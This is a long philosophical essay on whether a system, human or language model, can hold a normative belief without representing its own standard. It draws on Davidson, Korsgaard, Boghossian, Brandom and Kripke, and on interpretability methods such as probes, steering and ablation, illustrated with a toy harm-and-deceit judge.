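# Can a system hold a normative belief without representing its own normative standards?

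## Verdicts, standards and self-descriptions

A normative belief is a belief about how things ought to be, such as the belief that an act is wrong, that a promise binds, or that someone deserves blame. Descriptive beliefs, by contrast, concern how things are. People who hold normative beliefs can usually give some account of the principles behind them, though sometimes a poor one. Philosophers and psychologists therefore ask whether a person, or any other system, can hold a normative belief if nothing in it represents the standard it judges by. The question now matters in practice because large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, produce moral judgments and descriptions of their own values on request. Researchers who want to know what values a model picked up in training can look inside the model or ask it, but it is not obvious that either method reveals those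 values.

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing verdicts, standards and self-descriptions. A verdict is a normative state about a particular case, such as the judgment that a boy did wrong by mocking a crying child. A standard is the criterion that determines which verdicts a person or system reaches, such as how much weight harm gets. A self-description is a person's or system's claim about its own standards, values or tendencies, and it counts as a self-report if someone asked for it.

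The verdict is about the mocking, while the self-description is a descriptive claim about the judge, even when it uses moral words. "I weigh harm more heavily than deceit" is true or false depending on how the speaker weighs them. "Harm ought to count for more than deceit" is a normative claim, and a person can sincerely assert it while judging case after case by the opposite weighting.

That last possibility calls for two more terms. The operative standard is the one that produces the verdicts, whether or not it is stated anywhere in the system. The stated standard is the one that a person or model cites when asked for an explanation. Moral psychologists took this contrast from linguistics. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, separate operative knowledge from expressed knowledge. An outfielder runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball but cannot state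 the computation that took him there. He may also know that the ball travels along a parabola, but that knowledge does little to help him catch it. Similarly, English speakers say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" and never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", but few of them could give the rule. Hauser and colleagues also propose that all humans have an innate moral faculty whose principles are operative in this sense, but the distinction does not depend on that much bigger claim. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, also distinguishes the operative principles of intuitive judgment from the articulate justifications studied by Lawrence Kohlberg's earlier school of moral psychology.

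In a language model, a learned value is a standing tendency, acquired in training, to judge or choose by a certain standard, so it belongs with operative standards. A model's answer to a question about its values is a self-report, and we have to check whether it describes the learned value.

The puzzle about unrepresented standards concerns normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about norms. These are also easy to confuse with beliefs that are subject to norms. Every belief is subject to norms, including the belief that it is raining. For instance, one should believe what the evidence supports and should not believe a contradiction. A weather forecaster can satisfy every norm of evidence at work without forming any moral opinions there, and a bigot who ignores all evidence still holds many normative beliefs.

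### A toy judge

A made-up judge with two inputs keeps these things apart. For each act it receives one number for harm and one for deceit, and it outputs "unacceptable" when

3 × harm + 1 × deceit > 2.

An act with harm 1 and deceit 0 scores 3, so the judge outputs "unacceptable". An act with harm 0 and deceit 1 scores 1 and passes. Someone has also added a text module to the judge that prints the fixed sentence "I object most to deceit" whenever a user asks about its values.

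The verdicts follow a standard, since anyone who has the formula can predict them, even for acts nobody has entered yet. But no part of the toy states that standard. The two inputs describe the act, the score is a number about the act, the output is a verdict on it, and the printed sentence is about deceit. None of these has the content "harm counts three times as much as deceit". The self-description is also false, because a unit of deceit adds 1 to the score and a unit of harm adds 3. If the programmer had happened to type "harm" instead, the sentence would have been true, but the module would have been no more connected to the weights.

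A factual error in the toy would be a different sort of fault. If someone enters harm 1 for an act that hurt nobody, the toy follows its standard exactly but outputs the wrong verdict about that act. The mistake violates the norm of accuracy, which applies to all beliefs, and does not change the weights on harm and deceit.

If harm and deceit take only the values 0 and 1, deceit never changes the verdict in this example, because every harmful act scores at least 3 and every harmless act scores at most 1. The simpler rule "unacceptable if harmful" gives the same four verdicts. The two rules differ only when the values are graded. An act with harm 0.5 and deceit 1 scores 2.5 and fails, while the same act without the deceit scores 1.5 and passes. Even graded cases fix the numbers only up to a common factor, since 6 × harm + 2 × deceit > 4 gives the same verdicts as the original rule. Someone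 who wants to infer the operative standard from verdicts therefore needs well-chosen cases, and can recover only the ratios between the weights and the threshold.

### Three senses of "represent"

The 3 is in the code, but whether the system therefore represents its standard depends on which of at least three senses of "represent" is meant. A system may encode its standard as a content that it uses. The standard may be present only as a pattern in the system's dispositions, in what it would output for different acts. Or the system may ascribe a standard to itself, as the text module does.

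In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) uses a chess program to distinguish encoding from mere disposition. He starts with Daniel Dennett's anecdote about a designer who complains of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful for beating the program, yet nothing in the program amounts to a statement about early queens. Cummins shows that this can happen if the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first, turns to higher ones only when it finds no acceptable move, and favors aggressive moves in its scoring because the programmer had the middle game in mind. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the search reaches the queen much too soon.

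Cummins then considers a harder case, in which the program does contain the instruction to deploy the queen if the game is at an early stage. He denies that the program believes even this. He says it executes the instruction the way a rubber band executes "if pulled, then stretch". For belief, he requires a representation that exists in the running system, is available as a premise in reasoning, and is open to assessment against evidence. The program's representation of the board can meet those conditions, but the instruction does not. It may be stored in a file on the disk, but the software that runs the chess program reads that file, not the chess program itself.

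The 3 in the toy judge is in the same position as that instruction. This would change if the programmer moved both weights into a stored table that the judge consulted for every act and the text module used to compose its answer. Something in the system would then have the content "weight on harm: 3", the judge would use it, and the printed self-description would be true. The entry still would not meet Cummins's conditions for belief, since the toy cannot reason from it or revise it on evidence. Every verdict would be the same with or without the table, so verdicts alone cannot distinguish the two versions.

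Some philosophers hold that a system must grasp its standard to have a normative belief at all, and others think the right dispositions are enough. The toy system, with two inputs and a threshold, is too simple to settle that. It does show that a system can have a standard in one sense but not in another. The original version has a standard in its dispositions but encodes none, and it describes itself as having a standard that it does not follow.

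Encoding needs a tighter definition before anyone can test for it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity inside a model represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activity must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. The last criterion is meant to explain failures, as mistaking a noun for a verb would explain a botched sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing about success or failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for beliefs and instead requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Both papers keep some version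 of the requirement that the system use the information.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "represent", which different fields use differently. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews the concept across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science and sorts its uses into levels. At the most permissive level, anything that carries information represents, so a heart rate represents excitement. A stricter usage requires that the information bear on the system's goals and be in a format the system could exploit. The signal leaving the retina fails the format requirement because, although it contains the identity of the object in view, that identity becomes easy to read off only after much more processing. The strictest usage requires that the information play a causal part in what the system does. Baker and colleagues do not rank these usages as better or worse,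 and for many purposes the choice hardly matters. But it matters a great deal for a claim that a model represents its own standards, because evidence that it does so in the permissive sense is easy to find.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, mixing in material from earlier tokens. The hidden state is the vector at a given token after a given layer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a small model at the last token of each question, before the model starts its answer, and collects 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers each. That makes nearly 60,000 unlabeled numbers per question.

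A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from hidden states. In the linear case, which *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) writes out, the formula is

p = softmax(W**h** + b).

The vector **h** is the hidden state. W and b are numbers adjusted during training, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities p, one for each possible label. For a yes-or-no property such as "this act involves deceit", the probe computes a weighted sum and compares it with a cut-off. The researcher gathers hidden states for many texts whose labels she knows, adjusts W and b until the predictions fit the labels, and tests the probe on texts not used in training, all without changing the model itself.

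The toy judge has a kind of hidden state, the pair (harm, deceit). A probe with weight 0 on the first number, weight 1 on the second and a cut-off at 0.5 reads deceit from it without error. The probe succeeds because deceit is an input, and it would succeed equally well if the judge gave deceit a weight of 0. A researcher who took the probe's success as confirmation of the self-description "I object most to deceit" would be mistaken about the toy.

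A successful probe does establish a minimum for how much information the hidden state **h** carries about a property Z. If H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z | **h**) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, the information is the difference, I(Z; **h**) = H(Z) − H(Z | **h**). Harding points out that a probe's expected loss, a measure of how badly its probabilities fit the labels, cannot be smaller than H(Z | **h**), so the information is at least H(Z) minus the loss. For example, if half of all acts involve deceit, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the state carries at least 0.8 bits of information about deceit.

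A probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on what a model represents, so a failed probe shows much less than a successful one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, involving a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99 percent. The model had represented the board relative to the current player, which the researchers had not at first thought to test for.

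A probe's success does not show that the information reaches the output. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows the language model Pythia-6.9B through training and tests for information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which the model needs to choose between "waves" and "wave". Early in training, a probe can read this distinction from the hidden states before the model's output reflects it. The probe and the model's output stage read the same vector along different directions. Probes on random numbers stayed near chance, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the result.

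### Steering and ablation

To learn whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. Steering adds a vector:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

Here **v** is a direction that the researcher associates with some property, often found using a probe, and α sets how strongly to push along it. Lee and colleagues cite the best-known case, from 2024, in which researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it made the model produce text related to the bridge.

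Ablation removes something, either a whole component of the model or a single direction. For a direction **r** of length 1 the formula is

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **r**)**r**.

The product **h** · **r** measures how far the hidden state extends along **r**, and the formula subtracts that amount along **r**. In the toy example, the deceit direction is (0, 1), so ablating it sets deceit to 0 and leaves harm unchanged.

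| Harm, deceit | Toy intact | Deceit ablated | Harm ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 3, unacceptable | 3, unacceptable | 0, passes |
| 0, 1 | 1, passes | 0, passes | 1, passes |
| 1, 1 | 4, unacceptable | 3, unacceptable | 1, passes |
| 0.5, 1 | 2.5, unacceptable | 1.5, passes | 1, passes |

Ablating harm changes the verdict on every act that the intact toy had rejected. Ablating deceit changes only the verdict in the last row. A researcher who tested all-or-nothing acts and looked only at verdicts would conclude that the toy does not use deceit, which would be slightly wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that any claim about what a network represents should name the model, the layer, the property and the set of inputs. The last row illustrates why the claim should name the inputs.

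Steering can also mislead. Adding 1 to deceit for an innocent act gives a score of 1, and the act still passes. Adding 3 gives a score of 3, and the output flips to "unacceptable". But if real acts never have a deceit above 1, adding 3 puts the toy in a state that no act could produce, and the flip is only weak evidence of how the toy judges ordinary cases.

Intervening on real hidden states is harder than in the toy case because one vector carries many properties, and changing one may damage another. Harding therefore sets two requirements for a proper ablation. It should make every successful and plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the vector, and it should leave the vector's other information unchanged. She imagines testing the older language model BERT on the sentence "The man with the children waves at us" with the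 verb blanked out. If BERT uses the number of the nouns to choose the verb, ablating number should make "waves" and "wave" about equally likely. If "waves" remained more likely, the test would provide no evidence that BERT had relied on the removed information.

Lee and colleagues treat probes as evidence about formation, meaning whether an input produces a readable representation, and interventions as evidence about use, meaning whether that representation goes on to shape the output. In the toy, both methods reach only the things the standard weighs, such as harm and deceit. A researcher who can see the scores will find that a unit of harm moves them three times as far as a unit of deceit, but the toy contains no statement of that ratio. She could not train a probe to find one there, because a probe learns from differences between cases and the toy's weights are the same for every act it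 judges.

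## The case that a normative belief needs a grasp of the standard

The toy judge outputs "unacceptable" for every act with a harm of 1. Few people would say it believes those acts are wrong, but it is harder to say what it lacks. Some philosophers think a believer must be able to see that it could be mistaken. Others require that it endorse its impulse to judge as it does, or that it see how its grounds support its verdict. The toy judge can do none of these things. Philosophers developed these requirements to answer other questions, such as what thought is and where obligation comes from, so applying them to moral verdicts means combining and adapting them.

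### Belief and the possibility of error

Donald Davidson sets the bar for belief very high. In *Thought and talk* (1975) he begins with a dependence that nobody disputes, that of speech on thought. Someone who says "The candle is out" must intend to utter words that are true if and only if a certain candle is out, and must believe that these words do the job. His essay "Rational Animals" argues that thought also depends on speech. Applied to moral convictions, the argument runs:

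1. A moral conviction is an attitude to a proposition, as beliefs and intentions are, and a creature has such attitudes only if it has a large stock of beliefs.
2. A creature with such a stock of beliefs can be surprised, which involves coming to believe that an earlier belief of its own was false.
3. To think of an earlier belief as false, a creature needs the concept of belief, meaning the concept of a state that can be correct or incorrect.
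4. So a creature with moral convictions has the concept of belief.
5. Only a creature with language has the concept of belief.
6. So only a creature with language has moral convictions.

Davidson illustrates the second premise with a coin he believes is in his pocket. He empties the pocket and finds nothing. He could lose the belief and be startled without being surprised. To be surprised, he has to notice the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes.

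In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) adds the example of a robot that an engineer has given sensors, defenses and the capacity to learn, so that it survives in hostile country. Davidson holds that the robot's mistakes are mistakes only from our point of view, because we built it for a purpose. Similarly, an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food, since it never classified the poison as anything. The toy judge fits this description well. We can say that its verdict is wrong when someone has fed it a false number, but nothing in the toy could amount to the thought that the verdict is wrong.

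Davidson is just as strict about computers. Alan Turing had proposed that a computer thinks if an interrogator cannot tell its answers from a person's. Davidson objects that passing this test would show only that the machine had the syntax of the language right. To mean anything by its words, it would need a history of dealings with other speakers and with the objects they talk about. He allows that information, and even goals, can be represented in a system that does not have them. So on his view, moving the toy's weights into a stored table would count as encoding them but would not make them standards that the toy holds.

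Davidson admits that he cannot prove the fifth premise, about language, and offers an analogy instead. A person fixed to one spot cannot tell how far away things are without a second position to triangulate from. In the case of thought, another speaker supplies that position. The lack of proof hardly matters for the question about standards, because the argument could stop at step 4.

If the argument is sound up to that point, then anyone who believes that mocking a crying child is wrong also has the idea that such a belief could be false. That is a modest amount of self-knowledge. Davidson explicitly denies that all thinking is self-conscious, and he says that a thinker may have the idea of error without being able to articulate it. The thought "I may be wrong about the mocking" is about a verdict and leaves out what the thinker weighed to reach it.

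### Infants, dogs and missiles

Many readers will think Davidson's claim is already too strong, because dogs and babies seem to have beliefs. The philosopher Norman Malcolm describes a dog that chases a cat toward an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog barks up at the oak. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson asks whether the dog, in thinking that the cat climbed the oak, also thinks that the cat climbed the oldest tree nearby, which the oak happens to be. A person could hold one of these beliefs without the other, but for the dog the question barely makes sense. Davidson also doubts that the dog can think of something as a tree, since it probably has no views on whether trees grow, need water or burn. He grants that we explain and predict what dogs do by ascribing beliefs to them, and that we often have no better method. But an observer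 who knew nothing of engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile in the same way, and would be wrong. On this account, animals can discriminate and learn, but these abilities fall short of belief.

Critics have mostly attacked Davidson's claim that belief requires the concept of belief. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* defends a middle position, on which animals have simple thoughts. It finds Davidson's remarks about networks of belief helpful in marking the limits of animal thought, but it calls his claim about the concept of belief uncompelling. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) judges his defense of that claim and of his claim about language too compressed to be convincing.

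Much depends on how rich the concept of belief has to be. Psychologists often test for a rich concept by checking whether a child can attribute a false belief to someone else. On the traditional reading, children can't do this until about the age of four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed," and it would be strange to deny that they believe anything. Some newer experiments suggest that children understand false belief before they can talk. If they do, this objection to the fourth step of Davidson's argument fails, but the fifth step is false.

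A thinner version requires only some grasp that the world can differ from what one took it to be. Infants may have this grasp. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, then added a second. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if they saw one toy than if they saw two. They seem to have expected two and registered the mismatch. Monkeys also look longer at events that violate their expectations.

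A defender of Davidson can answer that the infants were startled rather than surprised, and looking times cannot settle which they were. But the defender must then explain what a creature without speech could do to show surprise, and Davidson does not rule such evidence out. He discusses Donald Weiss's story of Arthur, a superdog from another planet who has never met another creature. Arthur fails to hammer out a new metal, paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and builds a much hotter fire. Davidson says that if Arthur really is surprised, he has thoughts about his own beliefs. The dispute is therefore partly about how to describe behavior, and the infant experiments count for more than Davidson allowed. They weaken a general reason for thinking that infants could not have moral beliefs, though they do not show that infants have any.

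Another reply is to reject the conclusion Davidson draws from the robot, that the mistakes of a creature without the concept of error are mistakes only for an onlooker. Beliefs work together with desires. Malcolm's dog wants the cat, and its belief about the oak keeps it from getting the cat. The belief fails by the dog's own measure, and the dog can abandon it for that reason without ever thinking about beliefs. If so, a creature that never reflects can still have beliefs that succeed or fail from its own perspective.

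This reply is persuasive for beliefs about where cats are, but its use for normative beliefs is less clear. A child who approves of mocking may get everything she wants and never encounter anything that shows her she was wrong. Her verdict can fail from her own perspective only if it frustrates some desire of hers. A dislike of seeing others in distress might be such a desire. She could have it without reflecting on anything, and it would then serve as a standard for her verdicts that exists only in her dispositions. Holders of the stricter view would dispute that frustrating this desire makes the verdict incorrect, rather than just unpleasant to live with.

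### Endorsing an impulse

Korsgaard (2024), in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she first gave in 1992, can accept most of what people say about dogs. A lower animal's perceptions are its beliefs, she writes, and its desires are its will. What it cannot do is turn its attention to a perception or desire and ask whether to go along with it. People can, and in her view this ability creates the whole problem of the normative. Her reasoning, with a last step that carries it over to moral verdicts, is this:

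1. A person can step back from an impulse to believe or to act and ask whether it gives her a reason.
2. While she is asking, the force of the impulse does not answer her question.
3. To decide that the impulse is a reason is to endorse it on reflection.
4. Words such as "good" and "right" likewise mean that reflection has ended in success.
5. So a person who concludes on reflection that an act is wrong has endorsed her impulse to condemn it.

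The third step excludes two other accounts of the desire's authority. The agent might simply see that the desire, or its object, has authority in itself. Korsgaard rejects that kind of realism earlier in the lectures, arguing that people believe in such authority only because they are already confident that morality binds them. Or the desire might get its authority from something else, but then the same question arises about that source.

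Korsgaard's example is a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a newer, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and she could easily destroy it. She disapproves of injustice, but she has read David Hume and accepts his view that she does so because unjust acts tend to bring down the system of justice. Since this act would be secret, it would not have that effect. Her disapproval now looks poorly grounded to her, and she would cure herself of it if she could. Korsgaard then asks why the lawyer should give any more weight to her wish to do what is useful, since that is only another impulse.

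If the argument succeeds, it shows that a reflective person's reasons depend on an act of endorsement. Before the lawyer read Hume, she condemned injustice without knowing where her condemnation came from, but she surely believed that injustice was wrong. Korsgaard can say that the lawyer's feeling did not yet have authority. That would bear on whether the belief gave her a reason, but she would still have held it.

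A more direct argument that belief doesn't require endorsement starts from the same reflective ability that Korsgaard prizes. A man who grew up thinking divorce shameful might examine the belief, find nothing to support it, and notice that he still holds it, because he still thinks less of divorced friends. To change his mind by deliberation, he has to recognize the belief as his without vouching for it. If he endorsed every belief he was aware of, he could never catch himself holding one that he ought to give up. So a fully self-conscious believer must be able to hold some beliefs without endorsing them as true or well supported. Korsgaard could call what is left an impulse to believe. But it shapes his other judgments just as it did before, and it is hard to see what is missing except his approval.

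In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a reply to the lectures, Nagel (1996) questions an earlier point by asking why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could just passively observe what the unreflective self believes and does. The man in the example comes close to being such an observer. He also knows his own standard better than most people know theirs, which makes it awkward to treat endorsing a standard and representing it as the same thing.

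### Taking premises to support a conclusion

Paul Boghossian's argument, from his paper "What is Inference?", concerns the step from grounds to verdict. One belief can cause another without any reasoning. A man's belief that he has an exam tomorrow may make him anxious, and his anxiety may make him believe that he is ill, but he has not inferred the illness from the exam. What is missing, according to Boghossian, is that the man does not take the one to support the other. Much of the debate since has been about this requirement, the Taking Condition, which Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, quotes in full. For the boy who mocked a crying child, it gives the following argument:

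1. A person who concludes that the boy did wrong from the premise that he hurt the child has made an inference.
2. To infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that.
3. So she takes the hurt to support the verdict, and she reaches the verdict because she does.

Wright (2012) objects that this account describes reaching a conclusion, whereas inference is broader. People also draw inferences from suppositions, and from claims they think are false in order to show that they are false. The objection is fair but barely affects the argument here, because a moral verdict is normally a conclusion that someone accepts.

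The argument would show that the thinker grasps a relation of support between a ground and a verdict. This comes closer to grasping a standard than anything in Davidson or Korsgaard, since standards are made up of claims like "that it hurt her counts toward its being wrong." The word "because" also requires the thinker's view of what supports what to help produce the verdict, so the grasp could not be a comment that has no effect on the verdict, like the sentence that the toy prints.

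But it is not obvious what "taking" is. If it is a further belief that serves as an extra premise, a regress of rules threatens. If it is whatever happens when people infer, the condition is trivially true. Philosophers have proposed accounts between these two, on which taking is an intuition, an act or an aspect of belief itself. Even if some account works, the content of the taking need only be that one proposition supports another, with no reference to the thinker.

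Boghossian himself later described cases that fit the condition badly. An adult who remembers that it rained immediately concludes that the streets are wet. She seems to have no state of taking the premises to support the conclusion, although she could form such a thought if she tried. Children's reasoning in a game of hide and seek seems to lack the state as well. Most people's verdict on the mocking boy is surely at least as quick. Some verdicts may involve no inference at all, as when someone sees an act and immediately finds it cruel, and the Taking Condition does not apply to those.

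### From these capacities to a standard

Suppose all three arguments are sound, and imagine a woman who meets every requirement. She judges acts by the toy judge's formula, which counts harm three times as much as deceit. She knows she might be wrong, endorses her impulses to condemn, and takes harm and deceit to support her verdicts. She lets a mildly harmful act pass, then condemns a second act that does the same harm and adds a deceit. She notices that the deceit changed her verdict, and concludes that she minds deceit most.

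She is mistaken about that. Yet she has the concept of belief, endorses her verdicts, and is right that deceit supported this one. By the strictest tests on offer, she holds a normative belief, but she does not correctly represent her operative standard. She could also have held the belief without forming her incorrect representation of that standard.

The arguments do not seem to extend to her case. Davidson holds that nobody can entertain a proposition without knowing what it would be for it to be true. So to believe that mocking is wrong, a person must know what it would be for mocking to be wrong, which sounds like knowing a standard. But most of this inference fails on his own view, because a person can know the conditions under which a sentence is true without having any way to tell whether they hold. We understand the claim that the world will end without warning at some instant, though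 nobody could ever find it true. Competent speakers also need not be able to put their knowledge of truth conditions into words. Davidson's holism gives the extension better support. Just as someone with the concept of a tree must have many general beliefs about trees, someone with the concept of wrongness presumably needs general beliefs, such as that cruelty is wrong, and those beliefs do state standards. But Davidson insists that there is no fixed list of them, and nothing in his argument connects the ones a person has to the weights that drive her verdicts. The idea of error may even count against this extension, because a person who thinks she might be wrong has stopped treating her own way of judging as the measure of what is right.

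Korsgaard recounts Bernard Williams's argument about words such as "coward" and "brutality", which both describe and evaluate an act. Williams finds it implausible that someone could apply such a word with perfect accuracy while being completely unable to appreciate the value behind it. To apply the word to new cases, a speaker has to see the world as people who hold that value see it. This argument supports the view that some normative judgments require a grasp of the standard. But the speaker need not hold the standard, since Williams allows that someone can imaginatively enter into an outlook without sharing it. He also warns against assuming that every ethical practice implicitly involves reflection. For example, a knight who calls a lie dishonorable may have no general view of right and wrong behind the remark.

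Korsgaard's best material for closing the gap is in a footnote, where she discusses a person who acts like a wanton, following whichever desire is strongest at the moment. Korsgaard says that this person, unlike an animal, must take whatever she currently wants to be a reason for acting, and is therefore committed to the general principle that wanting something now gives one a reason to pursue it. Korsgaard adds that people regard the principle they act on as expressive of themselves, and that how a person thinks of herself determines which law she follows. Together these claims nearly amount to the thesis that a reflective agent represents her own standard.

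These arguments face two problems. The first is the step from endorsing an impulse to accepting a general principle. Nagel questions this step when he asks why the reflective self must decide on the basis of reasons at all, given that reasons imply something law-like. The second is that someone can be committed to a principle without representing it. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to theorems she will never think of, and the wanton is unlikely to have formulated the principle of wantonness. Korsgaard also denies that the mind is transparent to itself, and by a self-conception she means a description under which people value themselves, not a theory of what they are. A woman may sincerely value herself as someone who cares above all about honesty, while her judgments depend mostly on harm.

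Boghossian's Taking Condition avoids that mismatch, because it requires that what the thinker takes to support her verdict help produce it. But it only requires her to take something as support in each individual case. She might take a particular harm to support one verdict and a particular deceit to support another. To recover the ratio of three to one, she would have to compare many such cases, as an outsider would, and the condition does not require her to do this.

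The case needs the premise that nobody can be committed to a standard without representing it, and none of these arguments supplies that premise. Their defenders could make the weaker claim that a believer must be able to work out her standard and then accept or disown it. Most adults can do this to some degree, and that ability may well be part of what makes them answerable for their judgments. But the woman who was mistaken about her own weights believed that the second act was wrong before she had worked out the ratio. Working it out would change what she believes about herself, and perhaps her later verdicts, but it can't explain how she already had that belief.

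## The case that a standard can be held without being represented

An old argument suggests that a judge can't always work out her standard before she applies it. If applying that standard takes a second one, she would have to work out the second one first too, and so on. The woman who misjudged her own weights may therefore not have been merely careless.

### The Tortoise's notebook

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a comic dialogue in which Achilles tries to make the Tortoise accept one small step in Euclid. The step concerns the sides of a triangle, but a moral verdict works just as well:

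(A) Hurting a child for fun is wrong.

(B) This boy hurt a child for fun.

(Z) This boy did wrong.

The Tortoise grants A and B and asks why it has to accept Z. Achilles says that Z must be true if A and B are. The Tortoise has him write that down as a further premise:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

It grants C as well, but it still does not accept Z. So Achilles needs

(D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true,

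and after that an E. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles is still writing. By the Tortoise's count he has reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

Carroll doesn't state a moral, but readers usually conclude that the argument was complete without C. Moving from A and B to Z is something a thinker does, and another premise doesn't help a thinker who can't do it. The same regress threatens Boghossian's Taking Condition if the taking is one more belief.

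Standards produce the same kind of regress. Suppose a judge can apply a standard only by representing it and consulting the representation. She can consult it well or badly. If the standard is to condemn harm, she may wrongly count a child's boredom as harm, or overlook a humiliation. So there is a second standard for using the representation correctly. On the supposition, she has to represent and consult that standard too, which she can also do well or badly, so she needs a third, and so on. She would have to finish infinitely many consultations before her first verdict. Since people do reach verdicts, the supposition is false, and at some point a judge applies a standard without consulting a representation of it.

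The Tortoise seems to understand every sentence but refuses to draw the conclusion. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises the more basic question of what it takes to understand a sentence at all. A pupil has learned to continue number series on command. When his teacher orders "+2", he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, and then 1004, 1008, 1012. He thinks he has gone on in the same way. The teacher can tell him to write the next number but one after every number, but he may take "every number" to mean every number up to 1000. He might also take any further explanation in an unexpected way. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that shows in what people do from case to case.

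The philosopher John McDowell accepts that conclusion, but he does not infer that people act on rules they don't represent. On his view, as Ginsborg (2020) explains it in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, the problem arises only if we suppose that the mind holds nothing but bare signs and images. A person who understands "add two" has in mind a content that already requires 1002 after 1000, so she needs no second rule to continue correctly. If McDowell is right, the regress refutes the view that judges consult their standards as a mechanic consults a manual, though judges may still represent those standards. This is a good reply, but it assumes an understanding that a pupil still learning arithmetic doesn't yet have, and Ginsborg attacks it on that point.

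### Norms in practice, and why regularity is too little

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) builds a theory on the regress. Brandom argues that explicit rules can't be the basic kind of norm, because people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. To follow a stated rule, people must already be able to tell correct from incorrect performance in practice, without relying on a further rule. So norms are implicit in what people do before anyone makes them explicit. This argument is part of a larger plan, which *Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes as displacing representation from the center of the philosophy of language and starting from social norms instead.

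Brandom thinks a judge's standard can't just be a regular pattern in her behavior, even though that would end the regress by removing the need for a rule for using her rule. His reason is that some regularity fits whatever a creature does. Suppose the toy judge rejects every act with a harm of 1 for forty days, then lets one pass on the forty-first because a wire has come loose. It has broken the pattern "reject whenever the score is above 2" but kept the pattern "reject such acts for forty days, then stop." Both patterns fit everything it did through the fortieth day. To call the last verdict a mistake, we have to say which pattern the toy ought to have kept, and the record of its behavior doesn't contain that information.

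On Brandom's view, predictable verdicts are not enough to give the toy judge a standard, because nothing about the toy makes one verdict a success and another a failure. Saying that it has a standard is therefore imprecise, though hard to avoid.

Brandom looks for the missing ingredient in how people treat one another's performances. They correct, praise and punish, and can do so long before anyone puts the norm into words. A village might shame cowards for centuries without a definition of cowardice. But the village can also shame someone wrongly by its own norm, which would be impossible if "incorrect" just meant "what the village punishes". If it meant whatever the village regularly punishes, the problem of too many regularities would arise again for the punishing. Brandom accepts this, holding that the punishing can itself be correct or incorrect, and he does not try to reduce these norms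 to facts that involve no norms.

Many readers have wanted more from these arguments, and *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the first chapter, where they appear, one of the most unsatisfactory parts of the book. The negative half of the argument is stronger than the positive half. An account of unrepresented standards has to stop the regress without reducing a standard to a pattern of behavior.

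### Kripke's sceptic

One might try to meet both demands by appealing to dispositions, which go beyond the record because they cover what a person would do in cases that have not come up. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that dispositions are not enough.

Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

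x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

The sceptic says she should answer 5 if she wants to use the word as she did before, since all her earlier answers fit quus as well as plus. She might protest that by "adding" she meant counting out the first number and then counting on by the second. But the sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting only for small numbers. He is asking what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, as well as how she knows it, and if there is no such fact, there is nothing for her to know.

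The same sceptical argument applies to moral words. Suppose a girl has called hitting, snatching and name-calling "mean", always when someone did it to another child's face. She now hears that a boy imitates a classmate's stammer behind his back, and she calls that mean too. A sceptic could claim that her word covered only what people do face to face, so to be consistent she ought to call the imitation fine, and her earlier verdicts don't rule this out.

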